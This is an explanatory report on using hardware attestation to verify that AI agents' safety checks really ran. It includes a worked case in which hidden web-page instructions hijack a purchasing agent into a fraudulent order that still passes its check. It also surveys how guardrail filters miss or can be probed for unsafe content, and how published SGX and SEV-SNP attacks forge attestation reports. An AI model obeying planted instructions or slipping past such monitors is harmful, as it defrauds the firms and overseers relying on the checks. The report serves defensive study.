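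Newer phones generate their own keys and obtain short-lived certificates over the internet, so Google can revoke a single phone. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Phones using it switched to a new Google root key on 10 April 2026 (Bayton, *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*). Older phones with factory keys still use the old root, so a service must accept both roots to avoid rejecting honest users.

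Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation of its Core line, but kept it on Xeon server processors. Software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs depended on SGX, so newer PCs lost official support for playing them. A developer whose check has to run on customers' PCs can usually count on a TPM, which Windows 11 requires, but not on an enclave.

### From a hash to reviewed code

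The exchange proves very little if B gets the expected measurement from A. A could raise the order limit in the code to €1 million, measure the altered check and give B the resulting hash. Every verification would then succeed, because A's server would be running the program that matches that hash.

B therefore needs a reason to believe that the hash belongs to code that does what the two firms agreed. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, argues that a hash becomes meaningful only when someone ties it to something real, such as an audit. An auditor normally reads source code, but the processor measures the compiled program. Compiling the same source twice often produces two different files, because the build tools insert the date or a folder name, or order the components differently. The hashes then differ even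 though nobody has tampered with anything.

A reproducible build removes these variations, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. B, or an auditor it hires, can read the source, build the check and calculate M independently. B could avoid this work by compiling the check itself and sending A the finished program, but A would then have to open its confidential ledger to a program it could not easily inspect. With a reproducible build, both firms can confirm that the running program comes from source they have read.

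The build still has to start from sound source code and tools. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insider attacks on source code and build systems are particularly hard to spot. A supplier of components also won't read all the code. The rule on A's debts might take a few hundred lines, but the operating system in a confidential virtual machine can have millions. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that many customers could rely on one audit, or that vendors could publish their programs for anyone to examine.

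Publication is more useful with a transparency log, a public list that lets the publisher add entries but not remove them unnoticed. The log's operator regularly publishes a short hash that depends on every entry. Anyone who kept an earlier hash can ask for proof that the current log still contains all the old entries. Users also have to compare hashes with one another, because otherwise the operator could show different logs to different people.

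Apple applied this idea to Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles iPhone requests too demanding for the phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents the system as a way to keep personal data inaccessible to anyone but the user, and the design tries to keep out even Apple's own staff. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and to record the releases in a tamper-proof log. In a passage reproduced by ComputerBase, Apple explains that a phone encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log, so a server running unlisted software cannot read the request.

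This arrangement makes it hard for Apple to secretly give one user a special version of the software, since that version would have to appear in the log. It does not ensure that anyone examines what Apple publishes, and the images are compiled programs, which take much more effort to understand than source code. The hardware needs separate assurance, and Apple commissioned an outside audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use. In June 2026, according to Sina's *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (2026), Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, so other companies now supply and house some of the hardware.

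Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed releases, and the AMD version records these releases in a public log. Cohere says the code inside the protected machine is open source and reproducibly built, so a customer can rebuild the software and compare the measurements without taking Cohere's word for them. The program that compares the measurements on the customer's premises is also Cohere's, so a customer who distrusted the company would have to examine that program or write a replacement.

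## What does an attested check prove about an agent's behaviour?

A valid attestation report shows B that A's server started the agreed check, provided the hardware works as its makers intend and B has read the check's source code and rebuilt it to get the expected measurement. It doesn't show whether the order is safe to fill, which is what B has to decide.

Jin and colleagues examined the difference between these two things with a system called Proof-of-Guardrail ("guardrail" is their word for a safety check). They wanted to let a developer prove to strangers that an agent's response had gone through a published check, without having to reveal the agent, whose instructions and settings may be trade secrets.

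### A public check around a private agent

The design puts the check in a wrapper, an open-source program that handles everything going into and out of the agent:

1. The developer loads the wrapper, including the check and its settings, into a TEE, and the hardware computes the measurement m.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The hardware has already taken the measurement, so m doesn't depend on the agent.
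3. A user sends an input x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the check and produces a response r.
4. The wrapper obtains a new attestation report containing m and Hash(x, r).
5. The user verifies the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published wrapper, and hashes x and r to see whether the result matches.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on chat platforms. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The wrapper gave the agent only one route to its language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so every prompt, tool call and reply had to pass through the check. The two checks they used were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a tool that looks up factual claims on the web.

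They then simulated tampering by altering a line of the check 10 times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. This mainly confirms that they assembled the parts correctly, because a sound hash function or signature exposes such changes by design.

The enclave made the checks and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. For example, a typical response to one set of prompts took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole software environment in memory. The difference comes to about $130 a month, which a firm that sells components on credit could easily afford.

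In the demonstration, when users of the chat platform Telegram asked the agent for proof, the report contained a hash of the response but not of the input. This shortcut matters more than the cost, because such a report shows that the response went through the check, but the response might have answered a different question. If B received a report that covered only the word "passed", A could attach it to any order.

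### What the measurement leaves out

Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the wrapper correctly and to protect the attestation key. In their tests, the language model and the content filter, Llama Guard 3, ran on outside services. The measurement covers the code that calls the filter, but a user has to trust the service to run the filter that the wrapper specifies.

The agent is also outside the measurement. If it could run commands inside the enclave, it might exploit a flaw in the wrapper to get around the check. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts and other material that the machine doesn't execute later on. But even a prompt can do harm. On their project page, they describe a fictional investment assistant with hidden instructions to promote its owner's shares, even if it has to exaggerate. Attestation would stop the developer from secretly turning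 off a fact check, but users would still depend on the check to catch each exaggeration.

The checks made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and correctly passed 89% of the safe ones. When an example passes, the odds that it is unsafe change by this factor:

P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe) = 0.46 / 0.89 ≈ 0.52.

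So even if a user is certain that the filter ran, a pass only halves the odds that the content is unsafe. The published scores imply that about 23% of all the examples were unsafe. Among those that passed, 13% were unsafe.

These figures also hold only if nobody is trying to fool the filter. The check must be public so that users can work out its measurement, but this also lets the operator study it for weaknesses. If an operator could always find a harmful response that the filter accepts, P(pass | unsafe) would rise to 1, and a pass would be no evidence of safety. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise Proof-of-Guardrail as proof of safety, and advise users to insist on checks that researchers have tested widely. B's spending rule is less exposed to this problem because it uses arithmetic, and wording cannot change whether €25,000 exceeds €20,000.

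Newer filters can do better than 54%. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a filter trained on records of agents operating computers. It caught 95.2% of the unsafe cases in a separate benchmark, ATBench. Its overall accuracy was 86.4%, so its accuracy on the safe cases must have been lower than that. Filters designed for chat often caught very few unsafe cases in long records of this kind.

Two checks that run on the same model can catch very different shares of unsafe actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, caught 48% of unsafe computer actions when prompted to act as a filter. DeAction, an existing filtering system running on the same model, caught 21%. An attestation report doesn't include a check's accuracy, so B would need results from testing that check on the kind of task A's agent performs.

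*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the unmeasured agent with a system called Omega. Omega measures the agent, its language model and the policy, and combines the hashes in one report. It also runs the language model on a confidential GPU instead of relying on an outside service. A component that the agent cannot alter checks every message the agent sends to a tool or another agent against the policy before letting it through. In one example, a policy prevents an agent from adding a backdoor to a file that runs when the user opens a command window.

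A could let the hardware report its agent's hash without revealing the agent. B would then know if the agent had changed since the last order, but not what either version does. Even if B had full access to the agent, B could use the hash to identify the language model but not to predict its behaviour. Bodea and colleagues assume that once the system has validated a component, the component behaves according to its measurement. But a model with exactly the expected weights may follow instructions planted in a web page. Omega's policy can limit the damage only from actions it forbids.

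### Certifying a model before anyone uses it

B might ask for evidence about the model behind A's agent, such as its score on a safety test. Normally B would have to take the developer's word that the score is genuine and that A uses the tested model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to address both problems. An auditor encrypts its test code and questions so that only the TEE can read them, and the developer does the same with its model, so neither party sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and produces a report containing the score and hashes of the model, code and questions. The report goes into a public transparency log. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE confirms that it has loaded the audited model, then signs a statement linking the model, the score, the prompt and the response.

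Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in a Nitro Enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 per second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The researchers expect GPUs with confidential computing to bring the extra cost down to about five times.

The model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The design allows a developer to have a compressed copy audited and then offer users the original. An attestation report can prove that the copy was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In this case, their rates of toxic replies were close, at 2.4% for the compressed model and 2.6% for the original.

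A rate of 2.4% means about 12 toxic replies to the 500 test prompts. A valid report shows a user that a reply came from a model with that score, but not whether the reply itself is toxic. The user's prompts may also be quite unlike those in the test, so the rate could be higher or lower in use.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, apply attestation to more of a model's history, including its training data. They define a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For a test, the property is

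score = Eval(model, tokenizer, test data),

where the tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. The report contains a hash of the score and of each input. Other definitions cover training, later adjustments to the model and answers to users. A verifier can chain the reports together. For instance, one report might show that a model came from a particular set of training data, and another that the same model produced a given answer.

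Large sets of training data don't fit in protected memory, and training programs read them in random order, so an ordinary hash of the records, taken as the program read them, would be different each time. The system instead hashes each record together with its position in the data, turns the result into a number, and multiplies all the numbers together modulo a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, but it changes if the host replaces a record or moves it to another position.

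On a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, these measurements lengthened a 50-question session with Llama-3.1-8B from 227 to 256 seconds. They lengthened a single-question run from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because the system had to hash the whole model first. Attestation therefore adds much less time per task when an agent works through many tasks in one session than when it restarts for each one.

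If A used either system, B could learn which model produced the order and how that model had performed in tests. Neither system would examine the order itself, so B would still need a check on each action.

### Attesting what the agent did

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that collects evidence about the agent's actions. It is designed for shared supercomputers, where an attacker might hide instructions in a data file that a scientist's agent will read. The hijacked agent acts with the scientist's own credentials, so ordinary access controls don't block it.

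Before the agent starts, someone declares which files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, how long it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the agent's requests to open files, connect to other computers and start programs. Every second, the monitor's software signs a summary of these requests and sends it to a central service. The service compares the summary with the declared limits and can slow, suspend or end the agent's job. It also looks for one agent writing to a file that another soon reads, which may mean that two hijacked agents are passing data.

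Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack. It caught three without using signatures, which here means text patterns typical of known attacks. It needed signatures to catch the fourth, in which a compromised tool fed hidden instructions to the agent. Three conventional defences caught two attacks each, and a system that analysed each agent separately caught none. In trials on a real machine, with signed summaries every second, AEGIS detected all four attacks in about half a second. By then, a hijacked agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes.

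Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on only four attacks. When they disabled any one of four detection methods, exactly one attack got through. The tests therefore show little about how AEGIS would handle an attack that none of these methods was built to catch. AEGIS also raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7% (the upper 95% confidence limit, assuming the actions are independent).

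AEGIS detects a violation after it has begun. A half-second delay may be short enough to stop an agent from copying a large research database, but A's order would already have reached B. A check that must approve each order before it is sent, as in Omega, avoids this delay.

B also couldn't rely on AEGIS if A ran it. Li and colleagues assume that the defender controls the machines, that the operating system core, the monitor and the job scheduler are trustworthy, and that attackers don't have the signing keys. These assumptions are reasonable when a research centre protects itself from hijacked agents. But A would hold the keys on its own server, so a signed summary would give B no more assurance than A's own signed statement that the checks passed.

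In principle, B could combine AEGIS with attested hardware. If the agent and monitor ran inside a confidential virtual machine, the measurement could cover the monitor and the operating system core, and B could run the central service itself. B would then have good evidence of what the agent did in that virtual machine, though not of what a second agent did elsewhere.

### A valid report with a harmful order

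Even this combination compares actions only with the declared limits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action those limits fail to cover is not a violation.

Suppose A is honest and has done everything B could ask. The agent and the check both run in a confidential virtual machine, B has reviewed the check, and A's bank has confirmed the ledger. A owes its suppliers €70,000. On Tuesday, A's agent visits a web page to compare prices. The page contains hidden instructions to order 600 sensors at €30 each, for delivery to a warehouse A has never used.

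The order comes to €18,000, below the limit of €20,000, and would raise A's debts to €88,000, below the limit of €100,000. The check returns "passed", and B receives the order with a valid attestation report.

| B's question | Evidence | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agreed check run? | The measurement in the report | Yes |
| Did it examine this order? | The hash of the order, with B's challenge | Yes |
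| Did it use A's true debts? | The bank's confirmation | Yes |
| Is the order within both limits? | €18,000 and €88,000 | Yes |
| Did anyone at A want the sensors? | None | No |
| Does A use the warehouse? | None | No |

B ships the sensors and a thief collects them. A refuses to pay for goods that it never wanted or received. Nobody forged anything, and the check applied the policy correctly, but the policy has no rule about delivery addresses.

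The two firms can add a list of approved addresses, which would have stopped this theft but would not stop a hijacked agent from ordering useless parts for A's own factory. If the rule on single orders is meant to make large purchases wait for a manager, an agent could get around it by splitting a €27,000 purchase into three orders of €9,000. All three would pass, leaving A's debts at €97,000.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, also point out that attested code can still carry out a series of actions that nobody authorized. They propose a record that traces every lasting effect of an agent's work to a signed permission under a contract for that task, and shows that refused actions had no effect. Their design confines a hijacked agent to what the contract allows, but does not prevent the hijacking. A contract would have excluded the sensors if it had covered only the week's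 planned purchases, but not if it had let the agent buy any components within the two limits.

Mathematical proof can remove some errors from a policy. *Tether* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that a policy keeps certain properties through any sequence of permitted actions. The rule on A's debts shows how such a proof works. Let D be A's current debts, which start at or below €100,000, and suppose the check allows an order of value x only if

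D + x ≤ €100,000.

A's debts then remain within the limit after the order. The same reasoning applies to the next order, so no sequence of permitted orders can exceed the limit. The proof for the policy in *Tether*'s own tests covers seven properties. Such a proof can catch a rule that fails to do what its author intended, but only if somebody has stated that intention. If neither firm thought of delivery addresses, the proof would succeed and the thief would still get the sensors.

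Policies can also fail to cover things the agent ought to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing filters and their benchmarks mostly test whether an agent is doing something forbidden. Suppose A has promised to tell its suppliers if its bank withdraws its credit. If the bank does this and the agent doesn't tell them, the check has no action to block, and each later order can pass with a valid report.

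A longer policy would not let B see why the agent placed an order. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify and monitor agents, calls this the semantic intent gap. A TEE can confirm that the running code is the code that somebody loaded, but it cannot distinguish an agent's normal reasoning from reasoning that an attacker has hijacked. The survey leaves open whether cryptography could ever prove intent, and recommends research into human oversight at critical decisions. B could add such oversight by phoning A, on a number it already has, whenever an order names a new delivery address. A call on Tuesday would have revealed that nobody at A wanted 600 sensors.

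## Can the operator defeat the hardware through software alone?

The sensor theft required no hardware flaw. If A itself is dishonest, hardware flaws matter a great deal, and researchers have found many that an operator can exploit through software alone.

### What leaks from a shared processor

A side channel reveals a secret through the effects of a computation, such as the time it takes, rather than through its output. Suppose the check's signing routine processes its private key one bit at a time, taking 3 microseconds for a 1 and 2 microseconds for a 0. Someone who times the first four steps at 3, 2, 3 and 3 microseconds knows that the key begins 1011 without reading any memory.

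A TEE can leak in this way because it runs on the same processor as the operator's software. The two share caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and what one program leaves in a cache affects how fast the next one runs. A can measure this much more easily than another customer on the same server could. A's hypervisor decides when and on which part of the processor the virtual machine runs, and what runs alongside it. A can also restart the check until the measurements are clear.

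Encrypted memory can still leak information if the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same bytes, because an observer can tell when a value changes and when it changes back. Wilke exploited this on AMD SEV-SNP, which by default stops the operator's software from writing to encrypted memory but not from reading it. Intel's SGX and TDX block both reads and writes.

Many of the serious attacks on SGX used speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work may have touched secret data and left a trace in a cache. Writing a signing routine that takes the same time for every key does little to protect the key if the processor itself leaks it from the enclave.

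### From a stolen key to a false report

An attack that only reads memory can still harm B, even though the spending rule isn't secret and the debts in the ledger are A's own, because attestation depends on a secret key. In SGX, the software that signs attestation reports runs in an enclave made by Intel, and an attack that can read other enclaves may also be able to read that one. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes the theft of attestation keys from Intel's signing enclaves.

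With such a key, A can compose a report on any computer without changing anything inside an enclave. The report contains the measurement of the agreed check, B's fresh challenge and a public key whose private half A holds. The certificates lead back to Intel and every comparison succeeds, even though the check has never run.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues carried out this kind of theft for their SGX.Fail study, presented on the website *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. They took the attestation keys from an outdated PC and used them to sign their own reports. They then ran part of PowerDVD, a Blu-ray playback program, outside SGX. The service that supplies the program's decryption keys could not detect this and sent the keys.

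A published attack can greatly reduce how much a valid report raises B's confidence. When A had only a 2% chance of faking a report, a valid one multiplied B's odds by 50. If the attack raises that chance to 40%, a valid report multiplies the odds by only 1/0.4, or 2.5.

A smaller theft, copying the check's own private key out of protected memory, would also be enough. A could then sign anything with that key, and the attestation report for the key would still be genuine.

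### Four attacks on SGX

Foreshadow (2018) used speculative execution to read enclave data, including attestation keys, from a cache. Intel then updated its processors' microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, to clear the cache when the processor left an enclave. Updated machines also got new keys.

In 2020, SGAxe used a different leak to extract attestation keys from machines that Intel's attestation service still trusted. Intel again issued microcode and renewed the keys.

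ÆPIC Leak (2022) showed that an ordinary read could make the processor return leftover data directly, without a side channel. Some of that data came from enclaves, and researchers could recover attestation keys from it. Intel's remedy was the same as before. Downfall (2023) exposed data, including data from inside enclaves, as it passed through registers that programs often use for encryption. Intel's microcode update closed the leak, but Intel warned that some workloads could run up to 50% slower.

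These fixes protect B only if A installs them, and a dishonest A would prefer not to. B therefore depends on whoever judges the evidence to reject unpatched machines. SGX.Fail examined how quickly such machines were rejected.

When a flaw becomes public, Intel's attestation service may keep accepting unpatched machines for a while, so that computer makers have time to distribute the update. Van Schaik and colleagues looked at six common SGX flaws and found that makers took almost two months to release patches, with some products patched before disclosure and others months later or never. For ÆPIC Leak, the dates were:

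| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 29 November 2022 | Attestation can first tell patched machines from unpatched ones |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for that step |

For 112 days, a machine could still pass attestation despite a publicly known flaw with published attack code. Under Intel's original plan, it would have been 210 days. Even the earlier date only partly solved the problem, because popular servers and desktops were not due for updates until January 2023.

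The delay left Secret Network exposed. On this blockchain, users' transactions are encrypted, and every participating computer keeps the same master key in an SGX enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable PC, registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions, and extracted the key. They could have used it to decrypt every private transaction since the chain began, but not to alter the ledger. They told the developers, who stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022 and estimated that 4% of the computers already registered were potentially vulnerable. The researchers destroyed their copy of the key after proving that they had held it. Nobody can say whether someone else had extracted the key earlier.

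PowerDVD's maker chose to accept machines that Intel's service labelled out of date, because people who want to watch a film won't update their PC's firmware first. The PC in the experiment was still vulnerable to Foreshadow, four years after Intel's fix. B's choice is easier because it has only one customer's server to worry about. It can insist on the newest version, but it will then refuse some honest orders while A waits for an update.

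### AMD's year

Since late 2025, the most damaging published results have concerned AMD SEV-SNP. AMD calls its processor designs "Zen" and numbers them by generation.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) exploited a processor setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change, which gave them control over where a protected virtual machine keeps its working data. In four demonstrations they recovered an RSA private key, logged in without the password, and gained administrator rights in two ways. None of the four forged an attestation report, but A would not need to forge one if the recovered key were the one that the check uses to sign "passed".

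The other three attacks, all from researchers at ETH Zurich, exploit the same class of fault. Software that AMD does not trust can reconfigure the connections inside the chip so that the security processor's reads or writes go to the wrong place. This processor sets up the memory protections and signs the attestation reports. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed in *FABRICKED* that a misdirected write could leave the protections incomplete without any SEV-SNP mechanism detecting it. In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) reached the chip's internal settings from the hypervisor alone. *Mior* (2026) describes how to leave the protections incomplete while still passing the start-up checks.

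| Attack | Access assumed | Processors tested | Success | Forged reports? | AMD's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor, with two threads sharing a processor core | Several Zen generations, including fully patched Zen 5 | Deterministic; no rate given | Not demonstrated | Microcode, from July 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and unsigned firmware | Zen 5 | 100% | Yes | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
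| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Hypervisor | One Zen 4 and one Zen 5 model | 100% | Yes | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| Mior (November 2026) | Hypervisor, unsigned firmware and a device such as a graphics card | One Zen 5 model | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | Yes | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

An operator can carry out all four attacks through software alone. Mior requires a graphics card, but a server that runs a language model probably has one already. The Mior team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but didn't test them because it couldn't change the firmware on those machines. The success rate for Fabricked comes from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, and the details of Mior's tests come from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal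 Secrets* (2026).

The three routing attacks undermine two of the things B verifies, the debugging setting and the measurement. All three can switch debugging on in a machine that started with it off, so A could send B a truthful report and then read or overwrite the check's memory. They can also falsify the measurement. In the Mior test, The Hacker News explains, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software.

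This attack didn't require stealing an attestation key, because genuine hardware used the key inside the chip to sign a false measurement. That limits the damage somewhat, because A needs its own vulnerable machine and can't buy a leaked key from someone else, as a dishonest SGX operator could. But a single report from that machine misleads B just as one signed with a leaked key would.

### What to refuse after a patch

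To fix a flaw, the vendor releases new microcode or firmware, server makers include it in their own updates, and the operator installs it. The update must also raise the version number in the attestation report, because otherwise the operator could secretly undo it. The Register's *Spectre haunts Intel's SGX defense* (2018) describes early fixes with this weakness. An administrator could remove the protection, and code inside the enclave could not reliably detect the change.

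Key renewal deals with keys that may already have leaked. Intel and AMD both tie the keys used for attestation to the version number, so a thief who took the key for version 7 cannot turn it into the key for version 8, which only an updated chip can compute. This fails if the thief obtains the permanent secret from which the chip derives its keys, because the thief could then compute all of them and the vendor would have to revoke the chip itself. AMD (2026) says that one of BreakFAST's two flaws may allow arbitrary code to run on the security processor, which handles these secrets, although Giersfeld and colleagues forged their reports without running such code.

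After a recovery, B has to refuse three things that it would previously have accepted:

- a report with a version number below the first fixed one, however valid its signature
- a report signed with a key that belongs to the old version
- a "passed" signed with a key that the check created before the update, since A may have copied that key. The check must restart, create a new pair and go through attestation again.

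To apply the first rule, B needs to know the minimum version. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives a minimum for each affected series of server processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives minimums for most of the processors that StackWarp affects. The bulletin for BreakFAST also listed them until 24 September 2026, when AMD removed them without stating a reason. A verifier that relies on that bulletin knows which firmware A should install, but not which number in a report would show that A has installed it.

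In February 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw that could let a privileged attacker roll the SEV firmware back to an older version.

Even after an update, Secret Network's old transactions remain at risk, and B can't be sure about orders it shipped based on reports from before the update. B could go back to A's bank and compare those orders with A's debts at the time.

### Are the flaws running out?

The vendors have a reasonable case, because they accept that their designs should withstand a hostile hypervisor and they fix the flaws researchers report. AMD treated BreakFAST as in scope, but in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) it announced no fix for an attack that requires equipment attached to the machine.

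AMD also released fixes faster than Intel had for ÆPIC Leak. AMD told SecurityWeek that server patches for StackWarp had been available since July 2025, six months before the attack became public. Firmware fixes for Fabricked and BreakFAST came out at least four months before the researchers published. A verifier that required the newest version would already have been protected when these attacks became public.

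AMD's severity scores can understate the risk from a host operator. AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one version of the standard scale. The scale gives a lower score to an attack that needs administrator rights, which makes sense when the concern is intruders, but a host operator already has those rights.

The pace of discovery weakens the vendors' case more seriously. *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) describes an attack on every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. The four attacks in the table followed within thirteen months, as did *SKYFALL*, which describes a leak through leftover cache data and was published in the same week as Mior. According to The Hacker News, the SKYFALL team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine.

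Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix, so fixing one routing fault did not remove the next. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the group behind these attacks, argues that the chip's internal connections are too intricate to test exhaustively or to verify mathematically at scale. The group benefits if its subject is seen as important, but its results so far support the argument.

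These dates should worry even a strict verifier. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the fix for Zen 5 servers came out on 26 November. Mior was already possible by then, and AMD's first fix for it is dated 12 August 2026. So on the Zen 5 model that the Mior team tested, even the newest firmware left at least one way to forge a report for about a year. Very few people knew of these methods at the time, so how much B should worry depends on who A is. A small importer probably didn't know of them, but a state agency with its own researchers might have.

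Patches also spread slowly. In September 2026 or later, *CVE-2025-29943* from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, still listed the microcode packages in two stable Debian releases as vulnerable to StackWarp. Administrators could instead get the fix through a firmware update if their server's maker had issued one.

The routing attacks all concern AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's chips are safe. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel's equivalent mechanism but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented, and Giersfeld and colleagues call it an open question whether Intel's or Arm's chips have similar faults. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) has grown with each revision, adding Downfall in January 2024 and an attack on TDX in February 2025.

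Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to expect further flaws and plan their response. They suggest that Secret Network could stop registrations automatically as soon as someone announces a new attack. B could write a similar term into its agreement with A. Under that term, when news of Mior broke on 13 November 2026, B would have stopped shipping on credit and asked for payment in advance until A's reports showed a fixed version.

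## What changes when the operator can touch the hardware?

Insisting on the newest firmware was B's best protection against an operator limited to software attacks, but it helps much less if A can open the server. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory, and the last two worked on fully updated machines. All four exploit a design compromise in server TEEs, which protect far more memory than the first TEEs did, but less thoroughly.

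### What server chips gave up

A processor with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it on return. Early SGX, which ran on PCs, also detected whether somebody had altered data in memory (integrity protection) or replaced it with older data (replay protection, which provides freshness).

The early design gave every 64-byte block of memory a version number, which changed each time the processor wrote to the block. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), which proposes a different design, gives the size of a version number as 64 bits, or one byte for every eight bytes of data. An attacker could restore an old version number along with the old data, so a second layer of numbers protects the first, a third protects the second, and so on up to a few numbers inside the processor. The processor may have to fetch several layers from memory to check a single block.

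This tree of numbers takes up more space and time as memory grows. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains how Intel dealt with the problem. Each extra layer lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) says the move to servers was meant to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, or 2,048 times as much. That would have taken four more layers (8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096), and the first layer of version numbers alone would have filled 128 GB. Intel left out the tree, so the only remaining slowdown was a small delay for encryption.

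The 2021 paper also reports that server SGX customers lost integrity and replay protection against attacks on the hardware. Encryption still hides the data from someone who sees the encrypted bytes only once, such as a thief who steals a memory module. It doesn't reliably hide data from someone who watches the bytes change, as A could do on its own server for months.

These gaps are harder to exploit with software alone, because the processor also controls who can read protected memory. Intel (2026) explains that if ordinary software tries to read a TDX virtual machine's private memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted bytes. A device attached to the wires between the processor and the memory can read the encrypted bytes.

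### A code that repeats and a notebook without dates

Intel and AMD encrypt server memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted bytes.

To see why this is a weakness, suppose a factory manager leaves a coded note for the night guard every evening, saying either "lock the gate" or "leave it open". A neighbour who cannot break the code sees the note "XQJ" one evening and later finds the gate locked. If the same instruction always produces the same note, the neighbour will know what "XQJ" means from then on. A safer code would produce a different note each time, even for the same instruction.

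An attacker can build up a similar dictionary for memory. A signing key has far too many possible values to list, but a program that signs with it may process it a few bits at a time, and each of those pieces has only a few possible values.

The memory's lack of freshness protection is a separate weakness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops the owner from writing a new line, the old line stays, and the owner will later read it as current.

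For example, suppose the check records A's debts as €70,000 and later updates the figure to €95,000, but the update never reaches memory. Even though the encryption is working correctly, the check will go on reading €70,000. It would then approve an order for €18,000, because it would calculate A's new debts as €88,000 when they would really be €113,000.

An integrity code, a short value that the processor computes from the data with a secret key, would reveal a figure that A made up. But *SecDDR* (2022) points out that such codes don't prevent replay on their own, because an attacker can restore old data together with its matching code.

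### Four attacks in a year

DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory. "Server SGX" is the version without the tree.

| Attack | Systems | What the device did | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap (autumn 2025) | Server SGX with DDR4 | Watched memory traffic | Cryptographic keys |
| Battering RAM (autumn 2025) | Server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Redirected memory access | Protected data |
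| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Server SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Watched memory traffic | Intel attestation keys and forged reports; on AMD, a program's signing keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Server SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Discarded updates to memory | On TDX, private data and a forged measurement |

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that they extracted keys by watching memory traffic. They exploited the repeating encryption and didn't have to change anything in memory.

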